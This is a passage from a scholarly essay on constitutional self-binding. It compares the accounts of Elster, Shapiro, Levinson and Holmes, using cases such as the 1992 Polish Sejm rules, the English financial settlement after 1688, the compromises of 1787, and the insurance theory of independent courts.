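The first objection is strongest when the people under a rule can rewrite it by an ordinary vote. In 1992 the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, did this twice in four months. Its standing orders required a two-thirds vote to accept a Senate amendment to a constitutional bill, and also two-thirds to reject one. If neither side had two-thirds, the whole bill failed.

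In July the Sejm tried to end these deadlocks by letting a Senate amendment pass automatically unless two-thirds of the deputies voted against it. This gave the Senate a great deal of power, because half the senators and a third of the deputies could now decide the outcome of any bill, including a change to the constitution. In October the Sejm wanted to pass an interim text, the Little Constitution, without the Senate's amendments, so it changed the orders again. A Senate amendment to a constitutional law would now fail unless two-thirds voted for it.

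Suppose that 40 percent of the deputies support a Senate amendment to a constitutional law and the other 60 percent oppose it.

| Standing orders in force | Result |
|---|---|
| Before July 1992 | Neither side has two-thirds, so the bill dies |
| From July 1992 | Fewer than two-thirds are against, so the amendment passes |
| From 16 October 1992 | Fewer than two-thirds are in favour, so the amendment fails |

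The July rule in the Sejm's standing orders required a two-thirds vote to reject the Senate's amendments. The deputies changed the orders to remove that requirement, then immediately rejected the amendments. Elster classed this with the fictitious two-thirds rule that was supposed to protect Poland's constitutional court.

The US Congress also needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the president's veto, but it cannot remove this requirement so easily because the constitution sets it. To lower the threshold, Congress would need two-thirds of each house and then the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

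A second rule can forbid changes to the first, but then the same problem arises if the second rule can be changed. The German and Romanian constitutions each contain an article listing the provisions that nobody may amend, and neither article includes itself in the list. On a literal reading, parliament might therefore amend the article first and the protected provisions afterwards. In Germany the constitutional court can strike down an amendment that violates the constitution's basic principles, but then the protection depends on the judges and on whether others obey them.

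Someone can go around even a demanding amendment procedure. When Charles de Gaulle decided in 1962 that voters should elect the French president directly, the constitution offered two ways to amend it. He bypassed both by calling a referendum under an article that most jurists thought did not apply to constitutional amendments. The voters approved the change, and it has lasted.

Making lawful change very difficult may encourage people to break the rules. Alexis de Tocqueville, who served on the committee that drafted France's constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up in case it enrages them. The argument has some merit, because a majority that can get what it wants in five years has less reason to break the rules than one that cannot get it at all.

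### Too powerful to make a promise

The second objection, about enforcement, is clearest with an absolute ruler. When China freed its agriculture in the 1980s, farmers could not tell whether the policy would last or whether the state would let them keep their profits. Many spent the money on luxuries instead of investing it in their farms. Elster suggested that China's leaders might well have wanted to commit themselves to leaving the farmers alone. But because they held all the power, they could not give up the ability to interfere, and no promise they made was credible.

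In *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005), the legal scholar David Law compares this kind of problem to the puzzle of whether God can make a stone He cannot lift. His main historical example comes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who compared the seventeenth- and eighteenth-century English and French monarchies. Both needed enormous loans for their wars, but both had a record of seizing property and repudiating debts, so lenders charged them higher interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects. After the revolution of 1688, the English crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will. It was then able to borrow far more, at lower interest rates. The French crown accepted no such limits and eventually went bankrupt.

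As Law points out, the English had moved unlimited power from the crown to Parliament, so the state as a whole remained unbound. By British doctrine, Parliament can make or unmake any law and so cannot bind later Parliaments. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this continuing omnipotence, as distinct from self-embracing omnipotence, which Parliament could use once to limit its own power permanently. Law gave membership of the European Union as an example of a commitment that Britain could not make binding, and in 2018 Parliament repealed the statute that had brought the country in.

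Lenders trusted Parliament more than they had trusted the king, although Parliament could also have cancelled the debt. According to North and Weingast, this was partly because Parliament represented commercial interests that would not tolerate attacks on property. A rule can therefore be credible even when someone has full power to change it, provided they do not want to use that power. But the promise might not survive a change in Parliament's membership. Levinson cites later work showing that the credibility of Britain's debt depended on who sat in Parliament and which coalitions they formed.

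### Losing the right without losing the ability

In *Ulysses Rebound*, his 2002 reply to Elster, Scott Shapiro distinguished causal from normative precommitment. Causal precommitment changes what people can do later or the consequences they will face, as the mast and the addicted doctor's letter did. Normative precommitment changes what they have the right to do. A woman who sells her house may still be able to let herself in with a key, but she would now be trespassing.

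A parliament that adopts a ban on censorship gives up the right to censor. Its members can still vote for a censorship law, and might lose nothing by doing so, but they no longer have the authority to enact one. This loss of authority is real even if the ban can be amended. A tenant who can end a lease at three months' notice still owes rent for those three months. But if the tenant could end the lease at any moment merely by wishing to, it would be hard to see what the lease required. The Sejm could change its standing orders almost that easily.

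Losing a right does not physically stop anyone, so Shapiro also needed to explain why officials obey. Fear of punishment can be only part of the explanation. If parliament passes the censorship law, judges can refuse to apply it, and an official who enforces it anyway may go to prison. But judges and prison officers are officials too, and they follow rules when they punish others. If they follow those rules only because someone would punish them otherwise, that person also needs a reason to act, and if the reason is another threat, someone else has to carry it out. The regress can stop only with people who follow the rules without being threatened.

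Reputation does not fully explain their obedience either. An official who defies a court may lose the respect of colleagues and voters, but mainly of those who already think officials should obey courts, and their attitude is part of what needs explaining. Lenders need no view about the rule itself, since they care about getting their money back. But in Law's summary of North and Weingast, the risk of being refused another loan did not always stop a king from defaulting, particularly when his regime was fighting to survive.

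Shapiro's alternative was that officials accept the rule, which means more than approving of it. Officials who accept a rule stop treating disobedience as an option. A judge who thinks taxes are too low never considers raising them, because judges have no power to tax, so she never weighs the benefits against the risk of dismissal. A normative precommitment can therefore have causal effects by changing what officials are prepared to consider.

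This plausibly describes how officials usually behave, and it is fairly close to what Elster meant by constitutionalism, which no text can guarantee. But Elster left the political conventions that discourage tampering with a constitution off his list of precommitment devices, because he thought nobody understood well how they evolve. Makers can write an amendment procedure but cannot ensure that other people will be willing to follow it. Acceptance could therefore explain why a constitution lasts without showing that its makers bound themselves when they adopted it.

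### When an official stops accepting the rule

A president who has always accepted a two-term limit might, late in the second term, begin to consider a third. Disobedience is then an option again, because the acceptance that ruled it out is gone. If nothing else had been holding the president back, the limit was only a resolution and did not meet Elster's 1979 conditions for binding oneself, which required a process in the outside world.

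But presidents depend on other officials. If the officials who print the ballots still accept the limit, they will leave the president's name off, and if the judges accept it, they will reject the appeal. These people's attitudes constrain the president from outside, much as the rope constrained Ulysses. Shapiro's account therefore works well when a single official changes his mind and the others do not, but badly when most of them change their minds together. Makers who are still in power are quite likely to do that, since they often belong to the same party and face the same temptation.

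Levinson gives an example of such a general change. After a series of terrorist attacks, a president orders emergency detentions without legal authority, and most officials, judges and voters accept the order as legitimate. One could say either that the president violated the constitution or that everyone has in effect amended it. Hart's theory holds that a legal system rests on officials' shared practice of treating certain rules as binding. On that theory, the old limit is no longer law if enough officials have stopped treating it as binding.

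Officials may stop accepting a rule for good reasons as well as bad ones. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his office, and Levinson observes that many people would still say he was right. A sense of duty may therefore not be enough to hold a constitution together, because people with a strong sense of duty may feel that another duty matters more than following the constitution.

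### Madison's parchment

Levinson approaches the same puzzle through political science. Lawyers' frequent answer, that courts enforce the constitution, doesn't explain why people with armies obey judges. James Madison worried that rights on paper would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Roger Sherman, another of the American framers, wrote in 1787 that no bill of rights had ever bound a supreme power "longer than the honeymoon of a new married couple", unless the rulers had an interest in keeping it.

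Madison's solution was to give power to people whose interests would lead them to protect the right things. Levinson argues that this works only if those people have the right incentives and their positions survive. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist party tried to entrench itself in the American courts by putting its friends in judicial positions, but those positions gave them little protection. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law that the Federalists had just passed to reorganise the judiciary, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court.

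Levinson argues that constitutional arrangements can survive because powerful people gain more from keeping them than from fighting over them. The simplest gain is coordination. A party that loses an election may accept the result because the alternative is civil war, even if it would have preferred a different electoral system. Elections also make it easier to organise resistance to a government that ignores the result, because everyone knows at the same time that it has done so.

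Reciprocity works over a longer period. Suppose two parties expect to alternate in power, and each gains 3 in every term in which both respect an independent judiciary. A party that attacks the courts gains 5 in that term, but the other then retaliates and both get 1 in every later term. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to each term compared with the one before. It does better by respecting the courts if

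3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A party that cares at least half as much about the next term as about the present one should leave the courts alone. One that expects to be out of politics by then should not, if these gains are all it cares about.

This partly answers Shapiro's regress. Each party is the other's enforcer, so the threats no longer form a chain that needs a final enforcer. But both parties still have to agree on what counts as an attack on the courts, and they can't work that out from the calculation. They need some common understanding of the rule, which perhaps again requires something like acceptance.

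Reciprocity also helps explain why a rule can last even when those under it could easily change it. Levinson mentions the filibuster, which allows a minority in the American Senate to block most legislation. A majority of senators could abolish it, and in 2013 and 2017 majorities ended it for nominations. But for a long time majorities tolerated it, partly because they expected to need it themselves one day. The Sejm's standing orders and the filibuster were both rules an assembly made for itself, so the difficulty of amendment alone does not explain why the filibuster lasted so much longer.

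Other protections grow with time. Parties organise around an electoral system and lawyers build careers around a court, so they have something to lose if those institutions disappear. Some institutions also create their own defenders. For example, people who get the vote do not usually vote to give it up. Eventually, people may stop imagining alternatives. Levinson thinks these forces often protect institutions better than they protect particular policies, because an institution makes many decisions and nobody can predict them all. A university department divided into factions, for instance, might defer to its appointments committee even when a majority dislikes the latest choice, because each faction expects to get some of the appointments it wants and the alternative is to fight over every one.

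A rule can be hard to change without being part of a constitution. Levinson distinguishes formal entrenchment, the legal barriers to change, from functional entrenchment, the political difficulty of changing a rule in practice. Social Security, America's public pension scheme, is an ordinary statute, but the millions who depend on it protect it. In 2007 the legal scholar Ernest Young predicted that it would be harder to change than the constitutional right to abortion. The Supreme Court ended that right in 2022 without any amendment to the constitution's text. But a rule's survival is weak evidence that it is entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, have lasted because hardly anyone wants to repeal them.

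Levinson's account gives duty a smaller role than Shapiro's does, and his readers have disagreed about how small that role should be. In a published response, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argued that some of the commitment to the American constitution comes from a felt moral obligation, which brings him closer to Shapiro. Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, instead took Levinson's article as proof that Americans could give up the myth of an obligation to obey the constitution without society collapsing. That goes further than Levinson, who doubted only that moral obligation *alone* could explain why people comply, so it could still be part of the explanation. If habit and belief help keep a constitution in place, it is a little risky to assume that nothing would change once people stopped believing.

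### Makers who stay in power

Elster's account implies that makers who remain in office are constrained to the extent that they need other people's consent to change the rule. An assembly that can amend the constitution by itself, like directors who can amend their own company's charter, faces a much smaller obstacle than one that has to win a referendum. On Shapiro's account, even these makers can be bound in one respect, since they have no right to break the rule until they have properly changed it. But the effect on what they do depends on whether they, or enough other officials, continue to accept the rule.

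On Levinson's account, whether such a rule binds its makers depends largely on how secure they are in power and how old the rule is. A party that expects to lose power has reason to respect limits that will later protect it, while one that expects to govern indefinitely has much less to fear from retaliation. People take years to build careers, organisations and habits around an institution, and few have done so in its first years, when the makers are most likely to be in office. Their successors may find the same rule far harder to remove. The main exception is a constitution that settles a violent conflict, which can bind its makers from the start because breaking it may restart the fighting at once.

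## When binding others requires binding oneself

Rivals who end a war by writing a constitution usually each give something up, because neither will disarm without getting something in return. The resulting rules do not fit easily into Elster's revised view, which mostly treats binding oneself and binding others as alternatives. Shapiro thought this a false choice, and compared a constitution to a two-sided contract, in which each party accepts a duty so that the other will do the same.

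Suppose a farmer and a miller agree in spring on a price for the autumn wheat. If prices have risen by autumn, the farmer will want out of the contract, and if they have fallen, the miller will. The farmer would gladly hold the miller to the price and stay free himself, but no miller would agree to that, so the farmer binds himself in order to bind the miller. Neither signs because he fears his own weakness. On this view, Seip may have been right that politicians want to bind only others, but wrong that they never bind themselves.

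If the farmer breaks the contract, the miller can sue him. Rivals who write a constitution have no court above them, so each has to make its promise believable another way, for example by giving up the power to break it.

### Gaining by losing a choice

Elster analysed such promises as a game between two players, Adam and Eve. Adam decides whether to trust Eve, and Eve then decides whether to keep her promise to him. These payoffs fit his conditions:

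| What happens | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam does not trust Eve | 2 | 2 |
| Adam trusts Eve and she keeps her promise | 3 | 3 |
| Adam trusts Eve and she breaks her promise | 1 | 4 |

If Adam trusts Eve, she gets 3 by keeping her word and 4 by breaking it, so she will break it. Adam can foresee this. He would get 1 by trusting her and 2 by refusing, so he refuses and both get 2. Eve may be sincere when she makes the promise, but that does not help, because her incentives will have changed by the time she has to keep it.

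Now suppose Eve gives up the ability to break her promise. Adam is then choosing between 3 and 2, so he trusts her, and Eve gets 3 instead of 2. She gives up the chance of 4, but she would not have had it anyway, because Adam would not have trusted her. A penalty larger than 1 would also work, because Eve would then get less than 3 by breaking her promise. Even an unreliable restraint can be enough. If it holds with probability q, and Eve breaks her promise whenever it fails, Adam gets 3q + 1(1 − q) on average by trusting her, which is at least 2 when q is at least 1/2. So a constitution can make a promise credible by making it difficult, though not impossible, to break.

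The restraint may also cost something to set up. Eve will pay at most 1 for it, because that is what she gains from being trusted. At a cost of 1.5 it would still be worthwhile for the pair, who together gain 2, but Eve would not pay for it alone. Elster points out that Adam can't easily help, because Eve could keep the money and stay unbound if he paid his share in advance, and she has no reason to believe him if he promises to pay afterwards.

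In one of Elster's examples, the promiser lets an opponent enforce the promise. A firm and its workers may both prefer a rule that the newest employees lose their jobs first, because most workers want security and the firm wants them to stay. But in a bad year the firm would rather dismiss its least productive workers. Workers who foresee this are quicker to leave, which hurts the firm. The firm can make its promise credible by letting the workers form a union, which will enforce the rule. But the union will also ask for higher wages, so the firm may decide it is better off without one.

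Eve meets Elster's 1979 conditions reasonably well. She acts now to make herself keep a promise later, and she gives up a real option through something outside her own will. She would have preferred to be trusted and free, but this doesn't disqualify her, since Ulysses would also have preferred to be safe without the rope. Unlike Ulysses, who was mistaken when he begged for release, Eve is right that breaking her word would benefit her. Anyone who holds her to it can therefore do so only on the grounds that Adam relied on her, not that her earlier self was more clear-headed.

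### Committing oneself and committing others

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, calls a commitment reflexive when people commit themselves and transitive when they commit somebody else. He regards a purely transitive commitment as simply the exercise of power. Many commitments are both reflexive and transitive. When Hernán Cortés sank his ships in Mexico so that his men could not retreat, he also cut off his own retreat.

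To judge how far a rule commits its makers, Sánchez-Cuenca separates what the rule forbids from how hard it is to change. He imagines a government with fanatical religious views that writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. This government has made the ban hard for itself to repeal, but it never wanted the shops open, so the ban restrains only other people. He then imagines a government that writes in a ban on subsidies to public enterprises. This ban is also hard to repeal, but it stops the government from doing something it would be tempted to do whenever a state-owned firm ran out of money.

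Like the religious government, Elster's 51 percent who protected property expected to go on wanting what the rule required. But people who vote for the same clause can want different things, so the clause may be reflexive for some of its makers and transitive for others.

Sánchez-Cuenca adds that the more credible a commitment is, the less likely anyone is to make it, because the conditions that make a rule hard to undo also make it hard to pass. Elster notes that assemblies usually adopt a constitution by simple majority and then require more than that to amend it, so constitution-makers can often escape this problem, as the 51 percent did.

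### What each side gave up in 1787

Shapiro drew his cases from the American constitution. One was the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The constitution also barred any amendment to that clause until then. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had warned that their states would not join a union that could end the trade at once. New England's delegates wanted Congress to be able to regulate shipping by a simple majority, while many southerners wanted to require two-thirds. Each side gave way on the point that mattered more to the other. The convention approved the date of 1808 by seven states to four, with New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia against.

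For South Carolina, the clause worked like the Sunday shopping ban, since its delegates did not want to end the slave trade. In return, they gave up the two-thirds rule for shipping laws. New Englanders who disliked the trade were partly binding themselves, because they or their allies would soon sit in a Congress that could not ban it.

Benjamin Franklin, who had signed the constitution, came up against the clause's limits within three years. In February 1790, as president of Pennsylvania's abolition society, he signed a petition asking Congress to go to the limit of its powers against the slave trade. The House of Representatives concluded that it could not prohibit the import of slaves before 1808. Congress later passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution permitted it. The timing suggests that the clause had held Congress back.

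Pennsylvania had voted against the date, so Franklin had accepted it only as part of the whole constitution, as someone might sign a contract despite disliking one of its terms. This is still a choice, but a weaker case of self-binding than that of the New England delegates, who voted for the clause and got something specific in return.

The fugitive-slave clause required states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery in other states, so the northern states gave up the power to free them under their own laws. The southern states formally took on the same duty but gave up very little by doing so. The convention adopted the clause in late August 1787 with no recorded opposition, so it is hard to say what the North received for this particular concession beyond the union itself. The clause had no expiry date, and some of the bitterest conflicts over it followed a federal law of 1850,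 by which time every delegate was dead. That law ordered northerners who had not agreed to the clause themselves to help catch fugitives.

The division of Congress into two chambers was a more even exchange. Large states wanted representation by population in both chambers, and small states wanted an equal vote. The compromise gave each side one chamber, so neither could pass a law without the other's consent. Delegates from both camps went on to serve in Congress under this arrangement. Elster observes that the small states' half of the bargain is almost absolutely protected, because no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without agreeing to it. This partly answers his objection that a society has no outside party to hold it to its word, since the small states can use their veto to hold the large states to the bargain.

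A concession that a rival extracts can therefore count as self-binding in Elster's sense, though only of the strategic kind. New England's delegates were in Eve's position. They would have liked to have both the union and the freedom to act as they chose, but South Carolina would not join on a promise that Congress could break the following year. The delegates were not guarding against any weakness of their own. The game also includes only the two players' payoffs, so it leaves out the enslaved people who were harmed by two of these three bargains and had no say in either.

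### The English crown and its lenders

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast describe kings who were in Eve's position for most of a century. In 1617 James I borrowed about £96,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. Parliament distrusted these kings and refused them taxes unless they accepted limits on their power, so the kings searched harder for money elsewhere.

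The settlement after the revolution of 1688 resembled a contract. The crown gave up its power to act without Parliament, and Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government. The new king, William III, could then fight a major war against France. North and Weingast argue that the bargain held because both sides had reason to keep it. William wanted the money, and he knew that Parliament's supporters had already removed two kings.

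The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Before the revolution the crown had paid between 6 and 30 percent on small, short loans. Some of the later long-term loans were as follows:

| Year | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

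The amount borrowed jumped within a few years, but interest rates took four decades to fall to 3 percent. We would expect this if lenders waited to see how the new rulers behaved, though many other things can lower interest rates over forty years. Historians also dispute whether the new government was any more trustworthy. Pincus and Robinson quote Anne Murphy, who insists that its financial promises "were no more credible than those of previous Stuart monarchs". On a narrower interpretation, the Stuarts' main failing was that they ignored Parliament's constitutional rights, and the settlement was designed chiefly to secure those rights. The settlement would then look more like Parliament binding the king than a government binding itself.

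North and Weingast give several reasons, besides Parliament's ties to commercial interests, why it did not take over the king's bad habits. Only the crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it, so a favour to one group needed the consent of both. The royal administration that had enforced monopolies was gone, and many people would have opposed a new one. North and Weingast also claim that Parliament's leaders limited their own tendency to act arbitrarily by keeping a king, whereas the victors of the civil war had abolished the monarchy.

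Elster doubted this last claim because he thought that, like Lally-Tollendal's praise of the British parliament, it treated a useful effect as if it had been the purpose. North and Weingast give him some support in a footnote, where they say that the designers worried far more about restraining the crown than about protecting it from Parliament, and that the checks on Parliament weakened as the crown lost power in the later eighteenth century. Law, summarising their argument, writes of the revolution's "accidental genius". If the good result was an accident, it can't be evidence that Parliament meant to bind itself.

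The loans themselves are a better case. Parliament began to set aside the revenue from a specific new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a new loan to form the Bank of England, which would handle its loan accounts. If the government stopped paying the Bank, the Bank would have to stop payments at once, so ministers could not easily cheat their old lenders while drawing on new loans. The motive is fairly plain, since the government had to persuade people to lend it money for a war. Investors took up a third of the Bank's loan on the first day.

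### Courts as insurance

A government that creates an independent court gives other people power they can use against it. Sánchez-Cuenca describes this as a general problem of delegation. The more freedom a government gives to whoever enforces its commitments, the more credible those commitments become, but the more easily that freedom can be used against the government. According to the insurance theory, one possible explanation of Hungary's strong court, politicians accept this risk because they may soon be in opposition and need the court's protection.

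The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2003) developed the theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, a comparison of three Asian countries. South Korea's government and opposition negotiated a constitution in 1987, shortly before a presidential election that either side might lose. They created a strong constitutional court that citizens could petition directly. In Mongolia, where the former communist party dominated the drafting, parliament could reject the court's initial rulings. In Taiwan, the ruling party controlled the reforms, and the court was cautious at first. The pattern fits the theory, but three countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

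South Korea's later history also suggests that politicians who set up an independent court cannot count on it to protect them. The governing party's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won the election. After he left office, prosecutors charged him over a military coup in 1979 and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. In 1996 the constitutional court upheld the special law that allowed the prosecution.

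Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, modelled the idea formally as two parties that use a court to enforce mutual restraint. He found that the parties will keep supporting the court only if elections are competitive enough, its rulings are moderate enough, and both parties care enough about the future and about avoiding risk. An example with invented numbers shows why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose that without a court, a term in office is worth 100 to a party and a term in opposition is worth nothing. With a court, office is worth 60 and opposition 30.

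| Party's chance of winning | Average without a court | Average with a court |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 57 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 36 |

With these numbers, a party that cares only about its average result will accept the court if its chance of winning is below about 43 percent. A party that expects to win 20 percent of the time will therefore strongly favor the court, and one that expects to win 90 percent of the time will see no benefit in it. Two parties cannot both be below 43 percent, because their chances add up to 100 percent. Both will support the court only if at least one is worried enough about ending up with nothing to accept a lower average result.

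Many tests of the theory have used close elections as the measure of how much politicians want insurance. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, and the article it accompanies, argue that this leaves out how bad it is to lose. People buy flood insurance because a flood is both likely and expensive. For politicians, one of the gravest costs of losing office may be what their successors do to them. Epperly and Zeng therefore calculated

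demand for insurance = competition × (1 + share of past leaders punished).

Competition runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the legislature the opposition holds and how united it is. The second term reflects the share of the country's leaders since the Second World War who suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. If competition is 0.4 in two countries, the one that has punished all its former leaders scores 0.8 and the one that has punished none scores 0.4. By 1970, the share of leaders punished was over 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India.

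Epperly and Zeng compared these scores with estimates of how independent judges were in practice, using more than 2,200 yearly observations from 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. They looked at changes within each country, accounting for its income and how long it had been a democracy. Courts tended to be more independent when demand for insurance was higher, and the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. There is also some evidence that the insurance works. In *The Provision of Insurance?*, Epperly (2022) found that former leaders were less likely to be punished where courts were more independent.

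That finding complicates the larger study, because weak courts may be why a country has punished so many former leaders. To separate cause from effect, Epperly and Zeng also used two indirect measures. One was government revenue from sources other than tax, which helps incumbents stay in office. The other was the fate of former leaders in neighbouring countries, which might frighten a government without directly affecting its courts. The second measure is open to doubt, since neighbours often share political upheavals that could affect both the fate of former leaders and the courts.

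The study has two other limitations on the question of who is bound. It measures how independent judges are, which may depend as much on later governments' restraint as on the constitution's makers. It also leaves out what Epperly and Zeng call the premium, the limits a court imposes on a government still in office. They say nobody has found a way to measure how the premium varies. But the premium is what makes insurance a form of self-binding. A party that may well stay in power for another ten years puts its own freedom of action at real risk by setting up a strong court, while one that is sure to lose next month gives up almost nothing and is simply binding its successor, as the Federalists tried to do in 1801.

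Researchers disagree about how widely the insurance theory applies. Davis (2025), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, extends it to autocracies. She estimates the risk of losing office for each country and year, and argues that insecure rulers are more willing to tolerate independent courts because they fear reprisals. Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, hold that the theory explains little until a country becomes democratic. Boston and colleagues, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, propose instead that divided legislatures pass few laws and are too weak to discipline judges, who fill the gap. Courts would then be strongest where political competition is fiercest, as the insurance theory predicts, even though no politician had chosen to create a strong court.

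Politicians can also weaken the courts that could protect them after they lose power. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, reports recent attempts in several established democracies to limit judicial independence after unwelcome rulings. Some courts have resisted, while others have lost part of their independence. A government that attacks the courts may be confident of staying in power, or it may care more about winning now than about being protected later.

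### How long makers live under their rules

Even a maker who accepts a real limit is bound only while both he and the constitution last. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 national constitutions adopted since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They estimated that half end within about 19 years and only about a fifth last 50 years. If a delegate helps write a constitution at 45, it has a roughly even chance of ending by the time he would be 64.

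A typical constitution does not last long enough to bind many later generations, which weakens the idea that constitutions mainly bind them. Short lifespans give less support to the idea that makers bind themselves. Some constitutions are short-lived because the people who wrote them, or their allies, found them inconvenient and replaced them. Others end in a coup or an invasion. A maker can also be alive but out of office, so that the limits on government apply to somebody else. Finding out how often constitutions restrain their makers would require following the makers' careers as well as the texts.

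The study's findings on why some constitutions last longer fit the comparison with a contract fairly well. Constitutions tended to last longer when more groups had helped make them, when they were reasonably easy to amend, and when they were detailed. Groups that have bargained over a text have something to lose if it fails, and amendment lets them adjust the terms without replacing the whole text. These are patterns across many countries, however, and countries with peaceful politics may find it easier both to include everyone and to keep their constitutions.

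The American constitution is an extreme exception. James Madison, the last surviving delegate to the Philadelphia convention, lived under it for less than half a century before he died in 1836. Americans have lived under it for the 190 years since.

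## Holmes: constitutional rules as a condition of acting together

Nearly all the Americans who have lived under the constitution had no say in adopting it. On Elster's later view, its makers bound them. Stephen Holmes argued that they also gained from it, because people cannot decide anything together without rules for making decisions. His *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) opens with a question from the legal scholar Laurence Tribe: why would a nation that bases its laws on consent live under an old agreement deliberately made hard to change? The essay's epigraph is from Rousseau, who thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future.

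The essay appeared in a volume that Elster edited with Rune Slagstad, and again in 1995 as a chapter of Holmes's book *Passions and Constraint*. It defends the idea of collective self-binding that Elster later withdrew. It came out twelve years before *Ulysses Unbound*, so it is not a reply to that book. Holmes's 2012 essay, which uses the example of public borrowing, moved closer to Elster by rejecting the comparison with Ulysses, but it still defended self-binding.

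### A crowd without a procedure

Suppose a hundred people live in a valley that floods every spring, and they meet to decide what to do. Forty want a dam, 35 want a wall and 25 want to move the village. Those who want to move would rather have a wall than a dam. If the option with the most votes wins, the valley gets a dam. If the top two options go to a second round, the wall wins by 60 votes to 40. Until the residents have a rule, they can't decide as a group. They could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too. They would also have to settle who counts as a resident, who may propose options and when voting closes.

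The Hungarian philosopher János Kis defends Holmes in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). He restates the first step of the argument, that a collection of individuals becomes a collective agent only when it settles on a common procedure. The second step is that the procedure has to stay settled. Sánchez-Cuenca remarks that if politics consisted of choosing the rules of the game, there would be no game. If the residents choose the dam and anyone may then reopen the rules, the 60 who prefer the wall will ask for a second round. If they get it, the other 40 will look for a third rule, and nobody will build anything in the meantime.

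Finally, successors who inherit a working procedure can discuss the flood without first deciding how to vote on it, so the earlier generation has given them an ability they would otherwise lack. Holmes added, half joking, that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands".

This combines two acts, adopting a first procedure and making it hard to change. People who adopt their first procedure give up nothing, because they previously had no way of deciding anything. Elster's 1979 conditions required self-binding to remove some option, so under them these people have not bound themselves. They do give something up when they make the procedure hard to change. Sánchez-Cuenca draws a similar line with American trade policy. In 1934 Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half for three years. Sánchez-Cuenca counts this as a commitment because Congress gave away part of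 a power it held. If the constitution had given the president that power from the start, Sánchez-Cuenca would call it one of the rules of the game rather than a commitment.

A group almost certainly needs some procedure, but the case for entrenching one also depends on how often people would reopen the rules if they could. Britain's experience suggests that they might not do it constantly. Parliament can use an ordinary statute to change how and when the country votes. A 2011 law fixed the dates of general elections and, unless the government lost a vote of confidence, required two-thirds of the House of Commons to call an early one. In October 2019 the government failed to get two-thirds, so it set a date through a short statute that needed only a simple majority. Parliament repealed the 2011 law in 2022, but Britain never lacked a way of making decisions, because people still accepted majority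 voting in Parliament. Holmes's argument may therefore require only a few settled rules, which people might settle by habit or by entrenchment.

### Grammar and drunkenness

Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar. English speakers have to put words in a certain order, but nobody thinks of this as losing the freedom to speak, since without grammar there would be no sentences to say. The philosopher John Searle calls such rules constitutive. They have the form "X counts as Y" in a certain context. For example, a candidate who gets the most votes in a presidential election counts as the president. A speed limit is not constitutive, because people could drive before anyone set one.

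The comparison gave Holmes an alternative to an older defence of constitutions, which he summarised in the line "A constitution is Peter sober while the electorate is Peter drunk." On that view, voters would ruin themselves if they got whatever they wanted, and the founders were sober enough to prevent it. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, points out that Holmes's own model departs from this image. Voters would need a rule for counting votes even if they were all calm and wise, just as fluent speakers still use grammar.

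Holmes used the term autopaternalism for people giving up some choices to get their way in other matters. Consani illustrates it with minimum wage laws. If every worker is free to accept very low pay, competition for jobs may force all of them to accept it. A minimum wage takes that choice away from each worker and may leave them better paid, though some could lose their jobs. Holmes also wrote that constitutional restraints should serve "future aims currently unknown". Ulysses knew what he wanted and which act would ruin it, but founders who set up a legislature cannot know what laws people will want from it a century later.

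Holmes kept the language of restraint, however. In a later work he called constitutions "giant restraining orders", and Consani argues that in his theory the restrictive side outweighs the creative one. She also thinks autopaternalism retains some of the old distrust of voters, because it still treats them as weak-willed. That description fits another of her examples, someone who puts the alarm clock across the room to get up on time, but not the workers, who may have plenty of willpower and no way to hold out together for better pay.

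### Jefferson's nineteen years

Holmes placed his argument in a dispute that began soon after the American constitution took effect. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that the earth belongs to the living, and he used mortality tables to work out how long one generation's authority should last. He calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, if the population stayed the same size, the people who had been adults when a law passed would no longer be a majority. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that no generation should run up debts it could not repay in that time. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". Coincidentally, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that half of all constitutions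 end within about 19 years.

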